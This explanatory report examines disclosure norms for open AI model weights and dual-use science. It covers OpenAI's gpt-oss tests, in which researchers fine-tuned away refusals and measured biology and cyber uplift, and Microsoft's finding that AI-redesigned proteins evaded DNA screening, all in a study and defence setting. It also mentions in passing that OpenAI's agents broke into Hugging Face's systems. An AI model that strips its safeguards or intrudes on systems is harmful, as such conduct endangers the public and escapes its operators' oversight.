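Hosting the model was worth 22 in the original example. With a rival, it is worth 22 − 18*q*, because the rival's release turns a loss of 10 into a loss of 100. This equals the value of publishing now if the rival is certain to release (*q* = 1), and is higher at any lower probability. The example assumes that hosting brings the same benefits as open weights, which is not true for every user.

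A laboratory with many rivals should expect a high *q* even if each is unlikely to publish. If ten independent rivals each have a 19 per cent chance of publishing, *q* is 0.88.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone and everyone bears the consequences. In the paper's model, each person wants what is best for all, estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

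Suppose ten developers can each publish the same harmful model, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes it. This can happen even if no developer is reckless or greedy, because publication depends on the most optimistic developer, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value. Commercial pressure would make publication even more likely.

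If the developers instead publish only when a majority agrees, at least six of the ten have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 0.015 per cent, or roughly one in 7,000.

Both figures depend on the developers making their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, both chances would be 10 per cent. Even a smaller overlap makes a majority vote a much weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose all ten developers use the same public test, which has a 5 per cent chance of misleading all of them, and independent mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one developer publishes falls from 65 to about 45 per cent, but the chance that a majority approves rises from 0.015 per cent to 5 per cent, more than 300 times as high.

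Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem. If the model is harmless and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues count this kind of veto as a version of the same curse.

Developers can reduce the problem without holding a vote. A developer about to publish can ask why nobody else has, and treat the others' restraint as evidence against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher each person's threshold for acting should be, and it rises quickly even in small groups. If every developer in the example demanded enough evidence to cut its chance of wrongly approving a harmful model to 1 per cent, the chance that somebody published it would fall from 65 to just under 10 per cent. Some developers would then reject harmless models too, but a harmless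 model would still be released if just one developer approved it.

Laws can replace individual judgement within a country, but a similar problem remains between countries. If each government decides separately, developers can publish from the country whose government is most optimistic about the risks. This matters for open weights because people anywhere can download them.

### Warnings and leaks

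The same reasoning applies to information about a model. If 200 people know the details of a dangerous capability, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the public should have them, the chance that the details get out is 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if 20 people know. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, believing that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had each kept it secret.

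But people can also be wrong to stay silent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote, real or imagined, could include the people the secret affects, and many of them might have supported him.

Another reason to distrust a vote among insiders is that they are likely to make the same mistakes. Employees of one laboratory see the same internal evidence and share an interest in the laboratory's success, so their agreement to keep a danger secret is weaker evidence that secrecy is right than the same agreement among unconnected people. An employee who disagrees can still warn the public without giving the dangerous details, which does much less harm than publishing them if the employee has misjudged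 the danger.

### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was postponing the release of its open-weight model to run more safety tests. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong model, because an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away. They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

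Retraining cut refusals to almost zero with little loss of general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the published model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill.

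The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests, and the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web.

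Cybersecurity training made little difference to gpt-oss. The model scored below o3 on contests in which participants break into deliberately vulnerable systems. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level contest problem to reach a 75 per cent success rate. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

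Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own product, although outside groups gave feedback. The training data and tools were limited (the data contained no real zero-day vulnerabilities, for example), so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the tasks that worry people.

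The comparisons have flaws that bias them in different directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. But for biology, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by circumventing the safeguards. Real users of o3 face refusals and can lose their accounts, so publishing gpt-oss could add risk even if it is no more capable than that version of o3.

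The result also applies to only one model at one time. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Removing the knowledge before release

If attackers can remove refusals, a developer might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biological datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data added little safety. The researchers suggest that an attacker might also gain little by restoring the missing data.

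More thorough filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch in 2025 after removing text related to biological threats from the data. The models resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the request, for instance through a search tool.

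That exception matters because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their retrained biology model to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Filtering protects best against an attacker who needs hard-to-find facts. It will probably help less with cybersecurity, where finding flaws depends on general programming skill that customers want the model to have.

Safeguards on current open models are still weak. AISI reports that they barely hindered its tests of recent models in 2026.

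### How long the head start lasts

Closed developers already withhold their weights, so the time open models take to catch up roughly measures what withholding achieves. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measured the lag by finding when the leading closed model was last not significantly better than the best open one. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

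AISI tested the cyber ability of two leading open models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. Overall, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

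The gap may not keep shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 figure that puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber ability. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, an open model from July.

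Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used private tests and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

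Even eight months is not long for defenders, who cannot use all of it. If a laboratory takes two months to choose partners and give them access, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves them 2 to 5 months to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. Attackers can also use a published fix before it reaches users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

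The lag also gives a rough idea of *q*. A laboratory with a model well ahead of every open one can usually run a six-week test before anyone publishes an equivalent. If its model only matches the best open ones, it has much less to gain from waiting, because people can already download something similar. OpenAI was close to that position with gpt-oss.

Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3, announcing in August that it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes safety tests with vetted security partners during the delay. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious problem with a model, but it gives the world's software maintainers very little time to prepare.

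### What open weights are good for

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. It can adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Some kinds of safety research, including work at AISI, need direct access to the weights.

Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the volunteer who maintains an image library can't afford a closed model, nobody might search the code at all. The volunteer can also use an open model without being on a laboratory's list of vetted users.

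Kapoor and colleagues add that publishing a model's weights has a political benefit. When a few companies host all the capable models, they decide what the models may do for everyone. Published weights let other people make different choices, and let journalists and auditors examine a model without its maker's permission. But outsiders often also need the training data to find out why a model behaves as it does, and open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that supply the computing hardware.

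Hugging Face, which distributes open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

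A developer can delay release and still provide many of these benefits. It can publish an older model's weights after defenders have fixed most of the flaws the model can find, and the hospital and the volunteer then get a private, inexpensive model some months late. Until then, the delay most hurts people who cannot afford hosted access or cannot send their data to another company.

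## What disclosure norms do older dual-use sciences follow?

Physicists, biologists and cryptographers have tried to hold back dangerous findings while rivals remained free to publish. Some delayed papers, some stopped experiments, and some let a government agency read their manuscripts before publication. These cases are useful evidence on how such restraint works, but they are few, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the restraint.

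### The physicists who stopped publishing

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep any evidence of such neutrons secret. Enrico Fermi, who was studying the question at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10 per cent.

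In Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Isidor Rabi says that a 10 per cent chance of dying of pneumonia would get him excited. Szilard recalls that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

In March 1939 Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back papers already submitted to the *Physical Review*, an American journal. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris reported in *Nature* that uranium fission releases neutrons, and Fermi insisted that withholding the American papers no longer made sense.

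The group next sought a wider agreement. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. Publication continued freely for about another year. One refusal was enough to defeat an agreement that most of the others supported, an example of the unilateralist's curse. In April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released, and within days the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague told the German War Office that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

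In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published. Editors sent sensitive papers to the resulting Reference Committee, which could advise authors to delay publication. The historian Spencer Weart writes that the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only then, more than a year after the first attempt. By then much was already public. A review article by the Princeton physicist Louis Turner, published in January 1940, cited nearly a hundred papers from the year since the discovery of nuclear fission.

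In May 1940 Turner asked Szilard whether to withhold a short paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. Turner thought the speculation was too wild to do harm, "but that is for someone else to say." He withheld the paper, and it was published in 1946. In a letter reproduced by APS News (2024), John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, told a senior government scientist that he was sending a group of voluntarily withheld papers to the printer. Tate expected publicity and possibly criticism.

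Szilard also used the prospect of publication to pressure the government. He complained that nobody in the United States had done any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and April 1940. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon, which Tate (1940) acknowledged on 14 February. Albert Einstein then wrote a letter warning that the paper would appear unless somebody delayed it.

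The secrecy may have slowed the German project. Fermi and Szilard withheld a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists made a faulty measurement and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because the Germans also had other problems.

The absence of published research could itself reveal secret work. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

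### The biologists who stopped experimenting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

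About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to end a general pause of about seven months and resume most of the work, with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated danger rose. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

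Berg and his colleagues publicised the danger and postponed the experiments, which is nearly the reverse of what the physicists did. Their pause also met the conditions for a worthwhile delay, because they had a question to answer and a conference at which to answer it. The dangerous step was a laboratory experiment, so researchers could postpone it without keeping anything secret.

Most of the people at Asilomar wanted to do the research, and they left deliberate weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and in 1976 halted some of the work at Harvard for several months. The guidelines have still lasted nearly 50 years, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits them with establishing the framework for much of today's research. It proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes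 unnecessary requirements for low-risk work.

### The cryptographers who let the NSA read first

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods. Before then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had the subject largely to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its next conference might break the rules on arms exports. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages and attack American ones.

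The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought the two sides together in 1980. Its study group proposed a voluntary system the following year. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper and would give its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought no restraint was justified.

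The NSA objected to only a handful of the papers it reviewed, and the review system faded away over the following years. It relied on voluntary cooperation in a field that anyone with mathematical training could enter. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Such restraint can leave defenders exposed. In 1974 designers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened their own cipher against it, and that cipher became the American standard. At the NSA's request, they kept the attack secret. This protected an American intelligence method for about sixteen years, but designers who didn't know about the attack kept producing ciphers that were vulnerable to it. Academics rediscovered the attack around 1990 and used it to break some of those ciphers. The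 IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith told the story in 1994.

### The flu papers and the board that changed its mind

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011, NIH-funded researchers Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in the virus health authorities should watch for. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in August.

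The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The journals delayed publishing the papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

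The board's plan required a way to give the missing details to health officials and researchers who needed them. In February, 22 experts convened by the World Health Organization saw no practical way to do this and preferred full publication after a delay.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority said that the papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse and that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that the organisers had slanted the meeting towards publication.

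The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as sensitive technology, so he still needed an export licence, which he got in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the board's objection delayed them by about half a year. No one is known to have misused either paper, but that is weak evidence about whether the board was right, because an attacker would also have needed a well-equipped laboratory.

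### How the United States reviews dangerous biology

The day before the board's March vote, the US government published a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results people could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The government has since changed the policy several times:

| Year | Research covered | Who reviews it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins | Federal agencies check the projects they fund or plan to fund. |
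| 2014 | The same | Research institutions also check, before and during the work. |
| 2017 | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | The funding department reviews it before paying. |
| 2024 | Category 1: experiments of concern on a longer list of agents. Category 2: work that could produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen | Researchers check their proposals and keep checking during the work. Institutions and agencies review what they flag, and Category 2 gets a further review by the department. |
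| 2026 | Seven dangerous outcomes, with any biological agent | Researchers and institutions check first. An independent body reviews borderline proposals before funding. |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research institutions, expected it to give institutional reviewers substantially more projects to evaluate. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding elsewhere until the new policy was in place.

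The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaces the four earlier policies. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The possible consequences include information hazards, so dangerous knowledge can matter even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

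Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding, in the following steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could fall under the policy and confirms the answer in writing before applying.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes.
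4. A single independent body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The committee reviews a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into banned research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers said were not covered. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

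The rules on publication are much weaker. Plans for reducing risk can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. The policy suggests that editors consider stricter review, but it leaves the decision to publish to the authors and the journal.

The ban covers only federally funded research, though an institution that receives federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the policy itself says stopping all such research would require new legislation. The ban also excludes purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make a dangerous organism that was designed on a computer.

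The new policy has replaced the old ones, but parts of it are not yet working. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body. The policy gives them until mid-November to issue guidance in one passage and until January 2027 in another. Until NIH sets its own requirements, its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the projects it has flagged under the suspension that began in 2025. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still advised institutions to watch for the agencies' guidance.

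### A warning about something nobody can make yet

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. The scientists argued that it might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and have few natural predators, so that nobody could stop it once it had spread.

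Nobody can make such a bacterium now, and the scientists thought it was at least ten years away. They recommended that researchers not try to make one, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells. They published their reasoning with a long technical report so that other scientists could challenge it before anyone had built a career or a company on the idea.

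The warning carried an idea hazard, because it told malicious readers that mirror bacteria might be catastrophic. But it gave them nothing they could use soon, whereas funders could act at once. The July 2026 policy, which came about nineteen months after the warning, bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson calls this excellent in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that scientists still disagree about whether a ban is premature.

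### Giving the details to some people

In 2012 the WHO's experts could find no way to share the flu details selectively. By 2025 an organisation was ready to do something similar. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a *Science* paper by Wittmann and colleagues, examined the software that DNA manufacturers use to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software missed many of them. They did this work on computers and made none of the proteins.

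They told the companies and the government before the public, as security researchers do with software flaws. The makers of the screening software then improved it, and the updated versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The paper appeared in October 2025, roughly two years after the project began.

The paper describes the problem and the repair openly, but readers must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, for the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard, and experts check who each applicant is and how they plan to use it. Successful applicants sign an agreement on its use. The researchers wanted to let others repeat and extend the work without giving everyone the most hazardous parts. They also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system and provided for releasing the restricted material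 if it stops being dangerous.

The system can't stop a skilled team from producing similar data with public design tools. It mainly makes misuse slower and harder, and it requires IBBIS to decide which scientists are legitimate.

The repair also helps only where companies use it. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that from 13 October 2026 the American standard requires companies to catch sequences by what they do, even those that resemble nothing on a government list. The promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October. Harvard Medical School reports that, until July 2027, NIH-funded researchers need not buy from suppliers that follow the new policy, although earlier screening rules still apply.

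### Why restraint worked better in some fields

| Case | Who could act alone | What others could check | Defence | When restraint began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Physicists in several countries | Papers, but not secret research | None against a bomb | After the first discoveries |
| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number of laboratories | Published results, and later the laboratories | Containment | Before the experiments |
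| Cryptography | Anyone with the mathematical skill | Papers | Better ciphers | Before publication |
| H5N1 | A few specialised laboratories | Papers and funded projects | Surveillance and vaccines, both slow | Before publication |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Grant applications and papers | None known | Years before it is possible |
| Protein design | Anyone skilled with public tools | Whether screening software catches test designs | Updated screening | Before publication, while companies made repairs |

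Having few actors helped in 1974 but was not enough in 1939, when war was approaching and one well-known team refused. It also helped the biologists that academic scientists work largely for credit, since anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to admit it to publish the result. A company can profit from work it never publishes, so a similar promise from an AI developer is harder to check.

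American biology also has a funder that can refuse to pay, which is most of what makes the 2026 policy enforceable. The threat of losing a grant has little effect on a company that pays for its own research. The cryptographers' system had neither a funder with that power nor a small community, and authors could ignore it without penalty.

The choice of what to withhold depends largely on whether a defence exists. The protein researchers kept their finding quiet while companies repaired the software, and then published most of it. A delay like that would be pointless for mirror bacteria because nobody has a defence to prepare, so the sensible course is not to do the work. H5N1 was harder because the defences existed but were slow. Health authorities could look for the mutations, but vaccinating the world could take years.

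### The critics' case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy argue that it keeps information from the people who could build defences. In the case of the IBM cipher, the designers who needed to know about the attack weren't told. The same argument helped persuade the H5N1 board, because American officials were deciding who could read the papers, while the laboratories that might first see a dangerous mutation were in the countries where the virus was circulating. The argument is weaker when defenders can't do much with the details. In the flu case, it was unclear how many laboratories could sequence samples quickly enough to use a list of mutations.

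They also argue that a check before publication comes too late. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board made its recommendation. By the time the board acted, the virus was in his freezer, several reviewers had the manuscript, and it was public that the experiment could work. The board could protect only the remaining details. Withholding them still had some value, since they would save an attacker time, but refusing to fund the experiment would also have avoided the laboratory risk.

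The 2026 policy acts on this argument by moving the main decision to before the work starts. Wain-Hobson welcomes it partly because it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But reviewers must then guess what research will produce, and a bad guess can stop useful work. 虎嗅网 reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the site's source that the wording was so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

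Early review can also miss a danger that nobody expects. Around 2000, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. A committee reading their proposal might well have approved it. Under the 2026 policy, American researchers who got such a result would have to stop work and report it within 24 hours, but they and a journal would still have to decide how much to publish.

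## What norms exist for publishing AI research and test results?

AI researchers had nothing like the American biosecurity board when they first argued seriously about withholding a result. They usually put a paper online as soon as it was ready, often with the code and the trained model. In February 2019 OpenAI broke with this custom over GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user typed.

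### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It published a paper and the smallest model, which had 124 million parameters (weights), but withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

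OpenAI released the larger GPT-2 models in steps during 2019, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between steps it looked for signs of misuse, gave the larger models to outside research groups, and worked on software to detect machine-written text. Companies that restricted access to their strongest models in 2026 were also trying to learn from a small release before a larger one.

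By November OpenAI had four main findings:

- Readers believed the text. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, the full model's writing scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
- Extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, as researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed by doing so for four ideologies.
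- OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI said it was more willing to publish the full model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. This argument from marginal risk has the usual weakness that small increases add up. The last increase in model size raised the credibility score by 0.19 points, but the last two together raised it by 0.84.

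The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or competent propagandists may have used it without anyone noticing. Each stage also tested a weaker model than the one OpenAI was considering for release next.

In 2019 some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that academics could not check its claims without the model. Others thought withholding the model was futile. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 worth of rented computing. OpenAI's final release therefore added little to what people could already download.

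OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 model by only nine months, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. Critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm because far more capable models have been available for years. A better objection is that OpenAI never announced how much misuse would make it stop the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether any finding would have changed the outcome.

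### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute drew on computer security, where many experts believe that publishing flaws makes software safer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that this conclusion may not apply to AI.

Publishing a discovery can help some people misuse it and help others protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway, whether an adequate defence exists, how well each side can use the knowledge, and how quickly a defence can reach the people who need it.

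An invented example shows how much these factors matter. Suppose ten criminal groups could exploit a discovery, and three would make it on their own. Harm over a year is the number of groups times the share of targets still vulnerable times the number of months. If the discovery is a software flaw, defenders who hear of it repair 90 per cent of computers after one month. If it is a tool that imitates voices well enough to fool bank staff by phone, banks need six months to change their procedures, and the new procedures protect only half of their customers.

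| Discovery | Keep it secret | Publish it | Warn defenders privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 36 | 21 | 6.3 |
| Voice tool | 36 | 90 | 27 |
| Voice tool that nine groups would build anyway | 108 | 90 | 81 |

Publishing the software flaw is better than keeping it secret because the repair is quick and nearly complete. Publishing the voice tool is worse than secrecy because seven more groups get it long before the banks can respond. But if nine of the ten groups would have built the tool anyway, publishing it is better. A private warning is the best option in all three rows. This assumes, generously, that the warning does not leak and that defenders react as fast as they would to a public one.

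Shevlane and Dafoe explain why many misuses of AI resemble the voice tool more than the software flaw. A software company can write one repair and send it to millions of computers. There is no equivalent repair for people who might believe a forged voice or a false news story, so the defence may require institutions to change how they work. Private warnings are also harder to arrange, because a researcher can find a list of banks but not of the people who will read false news.

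"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but that AI researchers cannot assume the same about publishing their work. It does not conclude that they should publish less across the board. A model that finds software flaws falls between the two cases, because maintainers can fix the flaws it finds but cannot remove its ability to find more.

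### What the Partnership on AI recommended

Two years after GPT-2, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Two are for individual researchers:

1. Report more in papers, including what the work adds, what harm could follow and how much computing power it took.
2. Discuss possible harms routinely with colleagues.

Two are for the people who run research groups:

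3. Review possible harms early, while the team can still change the project.
4. Praise researchers who point out risks.

The last two are for conferences and journals:

5. Make the quality of the discussion of harms part of peer review.
6. Send papers that may be too risky to publish to a separate panel with wider expertise.

The last two are separate because an author who expects to be rejected for admitting a serious risk will leave it out. Ordinary reviewers should therefore judge how carefully the author has thought about the risk, and the panel should judge the risk itself. The panel could ask for redactions, a staged release or restricted access to the code. The figure for computing power helps the panel because it indicates what an attacker would need to build something similar.

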